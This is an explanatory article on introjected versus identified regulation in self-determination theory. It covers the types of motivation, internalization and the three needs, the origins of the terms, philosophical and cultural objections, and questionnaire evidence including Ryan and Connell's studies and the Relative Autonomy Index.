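# Introjected and Identified Regulation in Self-Determination Theory

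## Self-determination theory and its types of motivation

Introjected regulation and identified regulation are two ways of following a rule that came from other people. In introjected regulation, a person acts under inner pressure, to feel worthy or proud or to avoid guilt and shame. In identified regulation, a person acts because they consider the act or its purpose important. Both terms belong to self-determination theory, a theory of human motivation that the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed at the University of Rochester from experiments Deci began in the early 1970s. Researchers have since applied the theory to schooling, parenting, medicine, work and sport.

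### Four reasons for doing homework

A nine-year-old might give any of four reasons for doing her homework: the teacher will shout if she doesn't, she would be ashamed not to, she wants to learn, or it's fun. Her behavior would look much the same in each case. These reasons are slightly reworded from Ryan and Connell's *Perceived Locus of Causality and Internalization* (1989). Ryan and Connell interviewed schoolchildren about why they did their schoolwork, then drew up a list of reasons for other children to rate.

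The child who fears the shouting shows external regulation, which means she acts because of rewards, punishments or reactions that other people control. A sticker could motivate her in the same way as a threat. In *The “What” and “Why” of Goal Pursuits* (2000), Deci and Ryan expect such behaviour to fade once the reward or threat goes away, and to carry over poorly to other settings. For example, a child who does homework only because the teacher checks it would stop when the teacher stops checking.

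Under introjected regulation, a child has taken over a rule and enforces it herself, even without the teacher there. She feels guilt or shame when she skips the worksheet and pride when she finishes it. Deci and Ryan borrow an image from Fritz Perls, a founder of Gestalt therapy, who compared introjection to swallowing something whole without digesting it. The child has taken in the rule much as adults gave it to her, and part of her would still rather be outside playing. Because she rewards and punishes herself, introjected regulation should last longer than external regulation, though Deci and Ryan still call it relatively unstable.

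"I want to learn" is an identified reason for doing homework because the child accepts the purpose of the work. She may find the worksheet dull and do it for what it leads to. Self-determination theory calls this motivation extrinsic, a term it uses for anything a person does for the sake of a separate outcome, including outcomes she cares about. Many earlier researchers, including the psychologist Richard deCharms, had treated extrinsic motivation as always controlling, but Deci and Ryan proposed that some of it is not.

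The child who finds homework fun has intrinsic motivation, which means she does it because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself. Theories of how people absorb social rules usually leave this motive out because nobody had to pass it on to her. Ryan and Connell included it in their list because children in the interviews had told them schoolwork could be fun.

None of the four answers shows integrated regulation, which is identification that the person has also reconciled with their other values. A medical student may value both long hours of study and time with her children. While the two conflict, she identifies with both but has not integrated them. Once she has worked out how they fit together, she can study wholeheartedly. Deci and Ryan point out that even then her studying does not typically become intrinsically motivated, because she still does it for a purpose beyond the studying.

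The theory also includes amotivation, the lack of any intention to act. Ryan and Deci (2017), in *Self-Determination Theory*, trace it to feeling unable to do the task, seeing no value in it, or defiance. Defiance fits the label awkwardly, as they acknowledge, because a child who leaves a worksheet blank to spite her father is highly motivated, though not to do her homework.

Children have mixed reasons for what they do. A girl who enjoys fractions may also dread the teacher, for example. Ryan and Connell had each child rate every item on the list, from very true to not at all true. The labels therefore describe reasons, or the balance of reasons behind one activity, and are poorly suited to sorting people into types.

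### Autonomous and controlled motivation

Deci and Ryan arrange the types along a continuum and group them as follows. The integrated answer is an invented example.

| Type | What the child might answer | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Amotivation | (She has no intention of doing it) | Neither |
| External regulation | The teacher will shout | Controlled |
| Introjected regulation | I would be ashamed | Controlled |
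| Identified regulation | I want to learn | Autonomous |
| Integrated regulation | Learning fits with everything else I care about | Autonomous |
| Intrinsic motivation | It's fun | Autonomous |

In Ryan and Deci's account, behaviour is autonomous when a person assents to it and engages in it willingly, and controlled when the person feels pressured, whether by other people or from within. Deci and Ryan therefore group shame with a teacher's shouting, because both make a child feel pushed into something she does not herself want to do. Common sense would probably group shame with curiosity instead, because both motives come from inside.

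In self-determination theory, autonomy means endorsing one's own actions, not being independent of others. A boy who asks his mother for help with long division because he wants to understand it is acting autonomously, even though he depends on her. A classmate who refuses help because she would feel stupid accepting it is independent, but her motivation is controlled. Obedience can also be autonomous or controlled. A son may look after an ageing parent because he believes in the duty or because he dreads what the relatives will think.

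Confusion on this point has fed a long argument about culture. Some scholars have suggested that autonomy matters little to people in societies that stress duty to the group. Ryan and Deci's *Brick by Brick* (2019) names Hazel Markus, Shinobu Kitayama and Sheena Iyengar among them, and replies that these critics have misread the term, since people can do their duty autonomously. The reply succeeds as a point about definitions, but it narrows the claim to the idea that people everywhere do better when they endorse what they do. Ryan and Deci accept that cultures differ in how much they value autonomy or even speak of it. To support their claim, they cite a meta-analysis by Yu and colleagues, who found that people whose need for autonomy was better satisfied reported greater wellbeing in both American and East Asian samples. This correlation cannot show by itself that autonomy produced the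 wellbeing.

### Internalization and the three needs

Internalization is the process by which a rule or value that came from others becomes a person's own way of regulating behaviour. Deci and Ryan argue that people naturally tend to take up the demands around them and try to turn them into values they can endorse. This makes internalization something the child does, whereas some older theories presented it as something society does to the child. If the process stops partway, a rule may stay external, become an introject, or become an identification that the person keeps separate from their other values. Introjection is thus partial internalization, so the theory can explain it without a separate mechanism.

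People tend to adopt the rules and values of those they are attached to or would like to be attached to. In Ryan and Deci's example, a teenager who has fallen out with her parents may reject their standards and readily adopt those of friends she admires.

How far internalization goes depends, in the theory, on three psychological needs:

- **Competence** is the need to feel effective in what one does.
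- **Relatedness** is the need to feel connected to others, to care for them and have them care in return.
- **Autonomy** is the need to experience one's conduct as one's own, in the sense just given.

In self-determination theory, a need is a nutrient that a person requires for growth and wellbeing, whether or not they want it, just as someone with no interest in vitamin C will still get scurvy without it. Earlier psychologists used the word more loosely. Henry Murray's list from the 1930s included needs for dominance and self-abasement, but Deci and Ryan object that countless people live healthy lives with neither well satisfied. They say that a person must have all three of the needs in their own theory met.

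The needs contribute differently to internalization. Feeling related to her parents gives a child a motive for adopting their rules. She also needs competence, because she must understand what a rule is for and be able to follow it. Deci and Ryan hold that support for relatedness and competence can be enough to produce introjection. For the rule to become fully her own, she also needs autonomy support, which means that the people making demands of her give reasons, acknowledge her feelings and leave her some choice. She must be free to examine the rule and, where necessary, change it. On this account, a loving and orderly home without that freedom should tend to produce a child who follows the rules but feels pressured by them.

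Deci and Ryan report that they arrived at the three needs by looking for a concept that would tie together many experimental results on intrinsic motivation and internalization. It is therefore unsurprising that the needs organize those results well. The stronger claims that the needs are innate and that nobody flourishes without all three require separate evidence.

### Where the terms come from

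The perceived locus of causality is whether an action seems to start inside or outside the person doing it. The idea goes back to the psychologist Fritz Heider, who in 1958 analysed how people explain one another's conduct. Heider separated personal causation, where someone intends the result, from impersonal causation, where circumstances produce it regardless of anyone's intentions. In 1968 deCharms added a distinction within intentional action, between feeling like an "origin" of one's actions and feeling like a "pawn" of outside forces. A pupil who hands in homework under threat intends to hand it in but is still a pawn.

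Ryan and Connell then moved the boundary between internal and external from the person to the self, by which they mean the centre of experience from which someone initiates and endorses an action. An observer would place guilt inside the person, but the person who feels guilty may experience it as a force acting on her. Guilt can therefore be inside the person and outside the self. Without this distinction, there would be little reason to class shame with pressure from a shouting teacher, and the contrast between introjected and identified regulation would look arbitrary. However, only the person concerned has direct access to the boundary, so researchers depend heavily on what people report. Ryan and Connell acknowledge that they studied the reasons people endorse for their actions, which may differ from the actual causes.

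The term "introjection" comes from psychoanalysis. Pierre Sabourin's encyclopedia entry *Introjection* credits it to the Hungarian analyst Sándor Ferenczi, who used it in 1909 to describe how a neurotic person draws as much of the outside world as possible into his own sphere of interests. Sigmund Freud and Karl Abraham took up the term. Ferenczi later wrote that maltreated children introject the adult's guilt feelings, which is closer to the present meaning. Ryan and Connell took the term from two later analysts, Roy Schafer (*Aspects of Internalization*, 1968) and William Meissner (*Internalization in Psychoanalysis*, 1981). In their work, as Ryan and Connell read it, a person introjects a rule by taking it in and enforcing it through guilt, anxiety and worries about self-esteem. Self-determination theory kept this idea but dropped most of the surrounding doctrine about infancy.

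A third source, the work of the social psychologist Herbert Kelman, causes more confusion. His 1958 article, *Compliance, identification, and internalization*, distinguished three ways of accepting influence. *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (Kelman, 2006) restates the scheme and defines compliance as accepting influence to get a favourable reaction, whether a reward or simply approval. Identification is accepting influence to maintain a satisfying relationship that is part of one's self-definition. Internalization is accepting influence because it agrees with one's own values.

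Self-determination theory uses "identification" and "internalization" differently from Kelman. In Kelman's sense, a boy who studies because his admired older brother does is showing identification, and Kelman expects him to study when he has his brother in mind. For Deci and Ryan, identification is with the value of an activity and doesn't require a admired person. Its nearest counterpart in Kelman's scheme is internalization, a word self-determination theory uses for the entire process, including introjection. Findings about identification in Kelman's sense are therefore not findings about identified regulation.

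The two schemes also differ on approval. Kelman puts the wish for approval under compliance, along with rewards and punishments. Ryan and Connell count wanting the teacher to think well of you and people to like you as introjected reasons, but wanting others not to get angry as an external one. The wish for approval is therefore close to the border between external and introjected regulation, and how a researcher classifies it depends partly on the scheme they use.

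### The free-choice period

Because self-reports can mislead, experimenters also observe what participants do in a free-choice period, when they believe the task is over and may do as they like.

Participants usually work on a task, such as a set of puzzles, under one of the conditions being compared, such as with or without payment, or with or without an explanation of why the task matters. The experimenter then gives a reason for leaving the room for several minutes. The puzzles stay on the table, along with alternatives such as magazines. The researchers watch through a one-way mirror, or use some other method, to measure how long each participant spends on the puzzles during this time.

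External regulation is an unlikely explanation for time spent on the task during the free-choice period, because no reward or punishment seems to depend on it, provided that participants believe nobody is checking. The remaining explanations are harder to separate. One person may return to the puzzles out of interest, another because she thinks the skill is worth having, and a third because he did badly earlier and it bothers him. Researchers cannot distinguish these motives by measuring time alone, so some also ask participants afterwards how much they enjoyed the activity, how much they valued it and how free they felt while doing it. When people who carry on longer also report less enjoyment and less freedom, introjection is the more likely explanation.

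## What introjected and identified regulation mean

A man visits his grandmother every Sunday. Nobody watching him could tell whether his motivation is external, introjected or identified. To find out, one would have to ask what he is after, who rewards or punishes him, how the visits feel to him, and what would make him stop.

| | External | Introjected | Identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is he after? | His mother's approval, or an end to her nagging | Feeling like a good grandson, or not feeling guilty | Keeping his grandmother from being lonely, which he thinks important |
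| Who rewards or punishes him? | His mother | He does | Nobody needs to |
| How do the visits feel? | Imposed | Pressured, even when nobody is pressing him | Willing, though perhaps dull |
| What would make him stop? | His mother losing interest | Finding a way to feel all right about staying at home | Learning that the visits do her no good |

Deci and Ryan distinguish external from introjected regulation by who administers the consequences, but they define identification by whether the person recognises and accepts the underlying value of a behaviour. The same person can therefore enforce a rule on himself and also accept the value of following it, so his regulation can be both introjected and identified.

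How a man feels about visiting his grandmother depends mostly on inner conflict. In *When is Identity Congruent with the Self?*, Soenens and Vansteenkiste (2011) describe the conflict in introjection as one between approach and avoidance. A man whose motivation is introjected wants the self-respect that the visit brings, but he also wants to be free of the obligation. A man who identifies with visiting feels less of this conflict, although he may not enjoy the visit.

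The stopping conditions are an inference from the definitions, and they are probably the most useful of the four tests. Soenens and Vansteenkiste expect people to hold introjected commitments rigidly and to become defensive when someone challenges them. If a cousin points out that their grandmother sleeps through most of the visits, the introjected grandson may well get cross and keep visiting. He would feel free to stop if something relieved his guilt, for instance if his grandmother told him he had done more than enough. The identified grandson should treat the remark as information about whether the visits work, and perhaps start coming in the mornings.

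Feelings are a less reliable guide. The forms of introjection that Deci and Ryan list include "false self-ascription", which the psychologists Julius Kuhl and Miguel Kazén studied in the 1990s. It means mistaking a task that someone else assigned for one's own choice. A grandson who has absorbed his mother's wish in this way might sincerely say he wants to go.

### Three ways of acting for approval

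Soenens and Vansteenkiste give an example of external regulation in which an adolescent reads about law degrees because this earns the approval of his parents, who always wanted him to become a lawyer. The regulation is external because his parents control the reward.

In a second version of the case, his parents no longer care what he studies, but he still applies for law because he would otherwise think himself a failure. He now seeks his own approval by a standard he took from them, which is introjected regulation. In a third version, he applies because he thinks legal work is worth doing. This is identified regulation, even though he is also glad that his parents are pleased.

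Ryan and Connell divided the categories differently and counted a wish for the teacher's good opinion as introjected. They had some reason to, since people often want praise for its effect on how they see themselves. A father's compliment, for example, may let his son feel worthwhile for an evening. This case is mixed because both administer the reward, the father by giving the praise and the son by using it to judge his own worth.

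Imagining changes to the situation helps sort such cases. If the son would drop law once his parents could never find out what he studied, he was after their actual approval. If he would keep studying it in secret, his reason could be either introjected or identified. Suppose he then got his self-respect from somewhere else, say by becoming a much-admired guitarist. An introjected reason for studying law should weaken, since it was a means to feeling worthy, but an identified reason, such as his belief that people need good lawyers, should be unaffected.

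Enjoying approval is poor evidence of introjection, because people can learn from praise that they are good at something. Deci and Ryan report experiments in which positive feedback increased intrinsic motivation when people felt responsible for having done well and the feedback left their sense of autonomy intact.

### Pride, guilt and shame

Introjection has an approach form, in which a person acts to feel proud or worthy, and an avoidance form, in which they act to escape guilt or shame. A pianist might practise for four hours to feel exceptional, or to avoid feeling lazy. Psychologists often distinguish guilt about something one did from shame about what one is, but in self-determination theory, both count as avoidance.

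The pursuit of pride can be controlled, even though pride is pleasant, when the pride depends on what Deci and Ryan call contingent self-worth. Most pianists are pleased after a good recital and disappointed after a bad one. A pianist with introjected motivation also judges her worth as a person by how the recital goes. Since failure would make her feel unworthy, the approach form of introjection involves a threat even when she is thinking only of the applause. Ryan, Deci and colleagues, in *Building a Science of Motivated Persons*, accordingly treat introjection as a broad category united by a concern with protecting and raising self-worth.

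Separating the approach and avoidance forms of introjection helps researchers test whether guilt and shame account for all of its disadvantages compared with identification. Assor, Vansteenkiste and Kaplan (2009), in *Identified Versus Introjected Approach and Introjected Avoidance Motivations in School*, concluded that they do not, because the approach form also had very limited benefits compared with identified motivation.

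### Hard cases

Suppose a journalist believes in protecting her sources and would feel terrible if she gave one away. Her motivation is introjected if she keeps quiet to avoid that guilt. The fact that she would feel guilty isn't enough, because people who care about something usually feel guilty when they betray it, and Ryan and colleagues hold that guilt itself depends on experiencing oneself as the origin of an action. One could ask whether she would still keep quiet if a pill could remove the guilt in advance. If so, her belief in protecting sources is enough by itself to motivate her.

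She may also act for both reasons at once. Ryan and colleagues would describe this as a motivational profile high on both identified and introjected regulation, so neither would be her one "real" style. It would still make sense to ask which reason would keep her going if the other stopped motivating her.

Identified regulation can involve a cruel value, which is harder to accept for anyone who takes "identified" as praise. Suppose an official persecutes a religious minority because he is convinced that the country will be better without it. He accepts the purpose of what he does, feels no pressure to do it and would continue without orders. This is identified regulation by Deci and Ryan's definition, which doesn't require the value to be good.

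Defenders of the theory could answer that the official's hatred probably conflicts with his other values, such as kindness to neighbours, so he has identified with persecution without integrating it. That may often be true, but a man's values can be cruel and still be consistent with one another. Soenens and Vansteenkiste add that goals should also serve the person's own needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness, but the objection to persecution concerns the official's victims, not his needs. A colleague who shares his views but holds back because he was taught that hurting people is shameful may do less harm, even though his restraint is introjected.

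People can also identify with two roles that don't fit together. For example, a sales manager might believe in both meeting her targets and being honest, but leave a product fault out of her presentation to a customer. Ryan and colleagues would call these compartmentalized identifications. To integrate them, she would have to bring them into harmony with each other (horizontal synthesis) and with her deeper commitments (vertical synthesis). She might decide that only honest sales count towards being good at her job.

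Her conflict differs from introjection because she accepts the values on both sides. An introjecting manager would feel that she ought to be honest but wish she didn't have to be. Ryan and colleagues expect incompatible identifications to make people defensive at times, and Soenens and Vansteenkiste expect the same of introjection, so a manager who gets defensive when someone mentions the fault could have either kind of conflict.

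A person can also act autonomously when obeying an authority she has good reason to trust. For example, a patient may take a heart drug because her cardiologist recommends it, with no idea how it works. Her reliance on the doctor is compatible with autonomy, which Chirkov and Ryan (2001) also distinguish from independence. Internalization is supposed to involve grasping the reason for a rule, and she has a reason to follow the doctor's advice even though she doesn't understand the drug. She cares about her heart and thinks that following this doctor is a sensible way to look after it.

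Her trust should then respond to evidence. If she learned that the manufacturer was paying the cardiologist, she would want another opinion. A patient whose obedience is introjected might feel disloyal for even considering one. This responsiveness is a matter of degree, however, and the definition of identification sets no standard for how good a person's reasons must be, so a follower who trusts a guru on flimsy grounds and willingly does as he says also counts as identified.

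### The regress objection

The distinction in all of these cases depends on whether someone endorses a rule, and therefore on what endorsement is. Philosophers have argued about this since Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. Frankfurt observed that people have desires about their own desires. An addict may crave a drug and also want the craving not to determine what he does. Frankfurt held that this addict identifies with the wish to resist, and that if he takes the drug anyway, the craving moves him against his will. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is still just a desire, and asked what gives it any special authority.

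The objection applies to self-determination theory as follows:

1. A rule is a person's own if she endorses it, and an introject if she enforces it on herself without endorsing it.
2. She learned the standards by which she endorses things from other people, just as she learned the rule.
3. A rule that came from others does not become her own merely because it is now in her head.
4. By the same reasoning, a standard that came from others does not become her own merely because it is now in her head. She would have to endorse the standard as well.
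5. That endorsement would rest on further learned standards, which she would also have to endorse, and so on.

Either the series of endorsements never ends, and no rule is ever her own, or it ends at an endorsement that she simply happens to have. Identification would then differ from introjection only in having more steps.

This worry is practical as well as logical. Deci and Ryan mention women who strictly control their eating after other people have controlled them through evaluations and conditional regard. Suppose one of these women condemns her hunger as weakness and, on reflection, approves of condemning it. She endorses her diet at every level we might ask about. Yet Ryan and colleagues list pursuing a thin ideal among the areas in which psychologists have studied introjection.

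The theory's reply is that present endorsement matters and origins don't. Every internalized value began outside the person, so an outside origin cannot disqualify it. The third premise is therefore mistaken, because the problem with an introject is that the person doesn't endorse it. Similarly, a boy who learns from his teacher that seven eights are fifty-six can later check it by adding. It would be strange to insist that the belief still belongs to the teacher, or that it becomes the boy's only once he has justified the rules of addition without using anything he learned at school.

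As for the regress, Ryan and colleagues describe autonomy as a way of functioning that people can sense directly while they act. On that view, someone who acts willingly and without conflict doesn't need a further judgement to confirm that she is willing. Frankfurt later reached a similar position. He compared making up one's mind to checking a sum, which a person can reasonably stop doing once he is confident that more checking would give the same answer.

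This is a good answer to the complaint that all values are learned. It is less convincing for the dieter, who keeps reaching the same conclusion on reflection because other people shaped that reflection too. There are two ways to strengthen it.

Soenens and Vansteenkiste describe the self as a tendency towards growth that depends on the satisfaction of psychological needs. On this view, an identity that detracts from need satisfaction is alien to the self. This gives a plausible answer about the dieter, but it would let an outsider overrule her sincere account of what she values. It would also make the claim that people do better when they act from the self partly true by definition, when that claim is supposed to be an empirical finding.

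The other way is to ask how she came to endorse the diet. The theory already requires that a person be free to examine a rule before it can become fully her own. The philosopher John Christman has proposed a related condition for autonomy, that the person would not reject the value if she considered how she came to hold it. The dieter might well reject hers if she saw how her family's affection had depended on her weight. This repair seems better because it leaves the final say with her. It does make the reply less simple, since how a person adopted a value now matters, even though who first held it does not.

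Psychologists can use the distinction without settling this question. A grandson who would stop visiting if his guilt disappeared differs from one who would carry on, even if neither man's values are ultimately his own.

### The charge that autonomy is a Western ideal

Cultural psychologists object to the theory on other grounds. In a 1991 article, *Culture and the Self*, Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama contrasted an independent view of the self, common in North America, with an interdependent one, common in much of Asia. People with an independent view see themselves as separate individuals whose own traits and wishes explain what they do. Those with an interdependent view see themselves as part of their relationships and adjust their behavior to the other people involved. Hernandez and Iyengar conclude that interdependent selves pursue fitting in with their group rather than autonomy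 or independence, which is a problem for self-determination theory.

Experiments give this some support. In *Let your preference be your guide*, Savani, Markus and Conner (2008) found that people in India formed preferences about as quickly as North Americans but were slower to choose and less likely to choose what they preferred. Savani and colleagues attribute the difference to a "conjoint" model of agency, in which a good agent responds to what important others want and may hold back his or her own preferences. In the North American model, which they call "disjoint", a good agent chooses freely according to his or her own preferences.

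However, choosing against a preference doesn't by itself show that motivation is controlled. A woman who prefers to eat the last mango but leaves it for her brother because she thinks he should have it has identified rather than controlled motivation. This kind of preference is closer to intrinsic motivation, and identification matters most when preference doesn't motivate the action.

Research on duty challenges the theory more strongly. In *A Cultural Psychology of Agency*, Joan Miller and colleagues report that Americans tend to treat helping and similar obligations as a personal choice, while Indians tend to treat them as duties of a role. Americans also associate more satisfaction with acting autonomously than with meeting social expectations, while Indians associate high satisfaction with both. If an Indian son can be just as content doing what his family expects, the line between autonomous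 and controlled motivation seems to fall in a different place in India, or not to be very important there.

Defenders of self-determination theory would say that such a son has internalized the duty. *Autonomy in Family Decision Making for Chinese Adolescents* (Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues, 2013) applies the underlying distinction between endorsement and independence to decisions at home. For example, a girl in Shanghai might let her parents pick her school because she thinks they know more about schools.

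Chirkov, Ryan and colleagues (2003), in *Differentiating Autonomy From Individualism and Independence*, tested the reply with 559 people in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States. They asked about both individualist and collectivist cultural practices. Each kind included horizontal practices, which treat people as equals, and vertical ones, which stress rank or competition. Participants rated their reasons for following each practice, from outside pressure to full endorsement, and reported on their wellbeing.

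Chirkov and colleagues found that people with more autonomous reasons for following their culture's practices reported greater wellbeing in all four countries, among both men and women. This suggests that autonomy is different from individualism. If they were the same, endorsing collectivist practices should not count as autonomous, and autonomy should matter mainly to Americans. People had also internalized horizontal practices more fully than vertical ones. The theory can explain this, since hierarchy gives subordinates less room to examine a rule, but it is then not neutral between cultures, because it predicts that people will find some ways of organizing a society harder to make their own.

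The study is good evidence against equating autonomy with individualism. It is a weaker answer to Miller and colleagues, because none of the participants came from India, the findings are correlational, and participants had to sort their reasons into the theory's own categories. A son who thinks "I must, and I want to, because he is my father" has to divide that thought between pressure and endorsement, but Miller argues that he may not experience the two as separate.

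Some evidence from India suggests that the ideal of following oneself is not peculiar to the West. In *True-self-as-guide lay theory endorsement across five countries*, researchers asked 654 people in the United States, China, India, Singapore and South Korea whether the best way to make decisions is to follow who you really are. Endorsement was high in every country. But this doesn't show what people do when their family disagrees, and for some who agreed, being a dutiful son or daughter may be a large part of who they really are.

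## Whether questionnaires can tell the two apart

Most of what psychologists know about introjected and identified regulation comes from asking people to rate reasons for what they do. Across large groups, the ratings show a difference between the two. They are less reliable for telling which one motivates a particular person, partly because people who score high on one tend to score high on the other, and partly because people can be wrong about their own reasons.

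### The first questionnaire

Ryan and Connell wrote the first questionnaire of this kind for children in the third to sixth grades. They asked elementary school teachers what pupils need to do, and chose four behaviours from the answers: doing homework, doing classwork, trying to answer questions in class and trying to do well in school generally. After interviewing children about these behaviours, they drew up 34 reasons for doing them and gave the list to 355 pupils at a suburban school. Each child rated every reason from 1 (not at all true) to 4 (very true).

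Four of the reasons for doing homework illustrate the pattern Ryan and Connell were looking for. The table shows the correlation between each pair. A correlation of 1 means the ratings of two reasons rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. A negative correlation means children who rate one reason higher tend to rate the other lower.

| | The teacher will yell | I'd be ashamed | I want to learn |
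|---|---|---|---|
| **I'd be ashamed** | .30 | | |
| **I want to learn** | .12 | .34 | |
| **It's fun** | −.16 | .09 | .41 |

When students rate their reasons for doing schoolwork, shame (introjected) correlates about equally with fear of the teacher (external) and wanting to learn (identified), and hardly at all with fun (intrinsic). In general, the closer two reasons are in the theory's order, the more strongly they correlate. Louis Guttman described this pattern in 1954 and called it a simplex. Children's heights also follow it, since height at six predicts height at seven better than it predicts height at twelve.

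The pattern suggests a continuum because we wouldn't expect four unrelated motives to produce it. If fear, shame, wanting to learn and fun involve increasing amounts of autonomy, neighbouring motives have more in common than the two at the ends, so the correlations should shrink with distance along the series.

This first sample was not a fair test of the idea, however, because Ryan and Connell also used it to choose their items. They dropped eight reasons that either varied too little between children or didn't fit the pattern. They had also started with seven categories of reasons for schoolwork and reduced them to four, which had better statistical properties. They then tested the idea by giving the remaining 26 reasons to three new groups of children in upstate New York: 112 urban, 156 suburban and 450 rural. The correlations were in the predicted order in all three groups.

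In a second project, Ryan and Connell extended the method to prosocial behaviour. They asked younger children why they would keep a promise to a friend, be nice to others, not hit someone when angry and not make fun of a child who makes a mistake. For teenagers, they replaced some of these with questions about lying, stealing and helping someone in distress. They left out intrinsic reasons because enjoyment would be an odd reason for not hitting someone. External, introjected and identified reasons again followed the expected order in 268 urban elementary pupils, 186 rural junior high pupils, 304 rural high school students and 214 suburban high school students.

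### How far the answers overlap

Even if the types of regulation fall in the expected order, a questionnaire can tell introjected from identified regulation only if the ratings of the two differ enough. The next table shows how strongly ratings of introjected reasons correlated with ratings of external and identified reasons, the types on either side. Ryan and Connell corrected these correlations for measurement error, because such error makes two scales look less closely related than the things they measure.

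| Behaviour and sample | Introjected with external | Introjected with identified |
|---|---|---|
| Schoolwork, urban elementary | .44 | .74 |
| Schoolwork, rural elementary | .70 | .78 |
| Schoolwork, suburban elementary | .45 | .64 |
| Prosocial, urban elementary | .54 | .67 |
| Prosocial, rural junior high | .48 | .87 |
| Prosocial, rural high school | .68 | .88 |
| Prosocial, suburban high school | .93 | .61 |

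In six of the seven groups, introjected reasons were closer to identified reasons than to external ones. This fits poorly with self-determination theory, which classes both introjection and external regulation as controlled motivation. In the rural high school, the students who said they would feel bad about stealing were largely those who said that not stealing mattered to them. In the suburban high school, however, guilt was almost inseparable from fear of getting into trouble.

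One possible reason for the overlap is that children gave the answers they thought a good pupil should give. They filled in the questionnaire in class while an adult read the items aloud. Identified reasons were the most popular in every sample, averaging 3.23 out of 4 for schoolwork, compared with 2.32 for intrinsic reasons. "I want to learn new things" and "I'll feel ashamed of myself if I don't" both sound conscientious, so a child who wanted to make a good impression might agree with both. Ryan and Connell's data can't show how often this happened.

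Two things can correlate strongly and still be different, as height and weight are. The better test is whether introjected and identified reasons relate differently to something else, and on several measures they did:

- In the suburban elementary sample, Ryan and Connell also measured mastery motivation, which covers curiosity, working independently and liking a challenge. It correlated .50 with identified reasons and .04 with introjected ones.
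- Suburban high school students who gave more identified reasons for prosocial behaviour relied somewhat more on principles when judging moral dilemmas (.20). Introjected reasons had no such link (−.03).
- Among rural high school students, feeling good in a teacher's company correlated .23 with identified reasons and .09 with introjected ones.
- When children described how they react to failure at school, worrying and running themselves down went most strongly with introjected reasons, in all three samples that answered these questions.

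Other measures barely separated the two. Empathy correlated .31 with introjected reasons for prosocial behaviour and .34 with identified ones. Mothers' ratings of their children's motivation correlated .16 with introjected reasons for schoolwork and .17 with identified ones, and children who gave either kind of reason reported trying hard. The clearest differences are in how children describe their own curiosity and worries, and these descriptions come from the same children who reported the reasons.

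### Where the wish for approval goes

Researchers have since written similar questionnaires for work, sport, exercise and higher education. They agree fairly well on how to word identified reasons, most of which mention importance or value, but they disagree about how to treat reasons that involve approval.

Three of the six introjected reasons that Ryan and Connell give as examples concern the child's opinion of herself: she would feel ashamed, she would feel bad about herself, or it bothers her when she doesn't do the work. The other three concern whether other people think well of her, as in "I want people to like me".

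*The Multidimensional Work Motivation Scale* (Gagné, Forest and colleagues, 2014) classes social rewards such as praise as external regulation, along with material rewards such as money. Its 19-item questionnaire asks employees why they put effort into their current job, and 3,435 workers in nine countries completed it in seven languages. An introjected reason is that effort "makes me feel proud of myself", while an identified one is that the employee personally considers the effort important.

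A person who works only for other people's good opinion, and never judges himself by what he does, would get different introjection scores on different questionnaires. On Ryan and Connell's six example reasons, used with schoolchildren, he would rate three reasons 4 and three 1, for an average of 2.5. On a questionnaire for employees that counts praise as external, he would score 1 for introjection, the lowest possible, and high for external regulation.

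This makes studies harder to compare. For example, introjection might predict cheating when the teacher leaves the room in a school study, but not when the manager leaves in a workplace study. Pupils and employees may really differ. Or some children may have scored high on the school questionnaire because they care what the teacher thinks, and they lose their reason to behave once the teacher can't see them. A reader can't choose between these explanations without looking at the questionnaire items.

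Earlier questionnaires mostly described external regulation as seeking rewards and introjection as avoiding guilt, so a difference between the two could have been a difference between pursuing something pleasant and escaping something unpleasant. Gagné and colleagues fixed this by including items about pursuit and items about avoidance for both types of regulation in their new scale.

Introjected and identified regulation still overlapped, but the size of the overlap varied between groups. Their scores correlated .20 among employees of a Swiss insurance company and .75 among Indonesian lecturers. Poor measurement explains part of this gap, because the introjection items had low internal consistency in German. In the other six languages, introjection correlated more strongly with identified regulation than with external regulation, as it had in most of Ryan and Connell's samples. *Revisiting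 the Multidimensional Work Motivation Scale (MWMS)* (Trépanier, Peterson and colleagues, 2022) re-examined the questionnaire's content and structure in five further samples.

### Adding the reasons into one score

Many researchers combine a person's ratings into a Relative Autonomy Index, a single score that adds the autonomous reasons and subtracts the controlled ones. Howard, Gagné and Bureau (2017), in *Testing a Continuum Structure of Self-Determined Motivation*, give the standard formula:

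RAI = (2 × intrinsic) + identified − introjected − (2 × external)

If each rating runs from 1 to 4, the index runs from −9 to +9. Here are five imaginary pupils:

| Pupil | External | Introjected | Identified | Intrinsic | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Chloe | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| Dev | 2.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| Ella | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | +3 |

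Ana's score is 2 + 4 − 4 − 2 = 0. She believes strongly in her schoolwork and would be very ashamed to neglect it. Ben's score is 2 + 1 − 1 − 2 = 0, though he has none of the four reasons for working and presumably does very little. Chloe works only from shame and Dev from a moderate fear of the teacher, but their scores also match each other.

The index separates Chloe from Ella, who works only because she thinks the work is important, but it fails with pupils like Ana, whose two strong reasons cancel out. The correlations above suggest that such pupils are common, so anyone comparing introjected with identified regulation should keep the two scores separate.

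The weights are also open to question. Subtracting introjection treats it as purely harmful to autonomy, but Howard and colleagues point out that introjection covers pride as well as shame. Other critics object that the index is a difference between scores. Such differences are often unreliable, and when the index predicts something, researchers can't tell which of the four reasons is responsible.

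### The dispute over the continuum

The index makes sense only if the types of motivation are different amounts of one thing, as cold, warm and hot are different amounts of heat. Psychologists have argued for more than a decade about whether they are. Marylène Gagné, who led the work on the employee questionnaire, is an author of major papers on both sides.

In *Evidence Against the Continuum Structure Underlying Motivation Measures Derived From Self-Determination Theory*, Chemolli and Gagné (2014) applied Rasch analysis to the employee questionnaire and to the Academic Motivation Scale, which measures students' reasons for studying. In a Rasch model, every person and every item has a position on a single line, and the further along it a person is, the more likely they are to agree with any given item. If motivation were one quantity, people's answers should fit this model. They didn't, and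 Chemolli and Gagné concluded that researchers should stop using the index.

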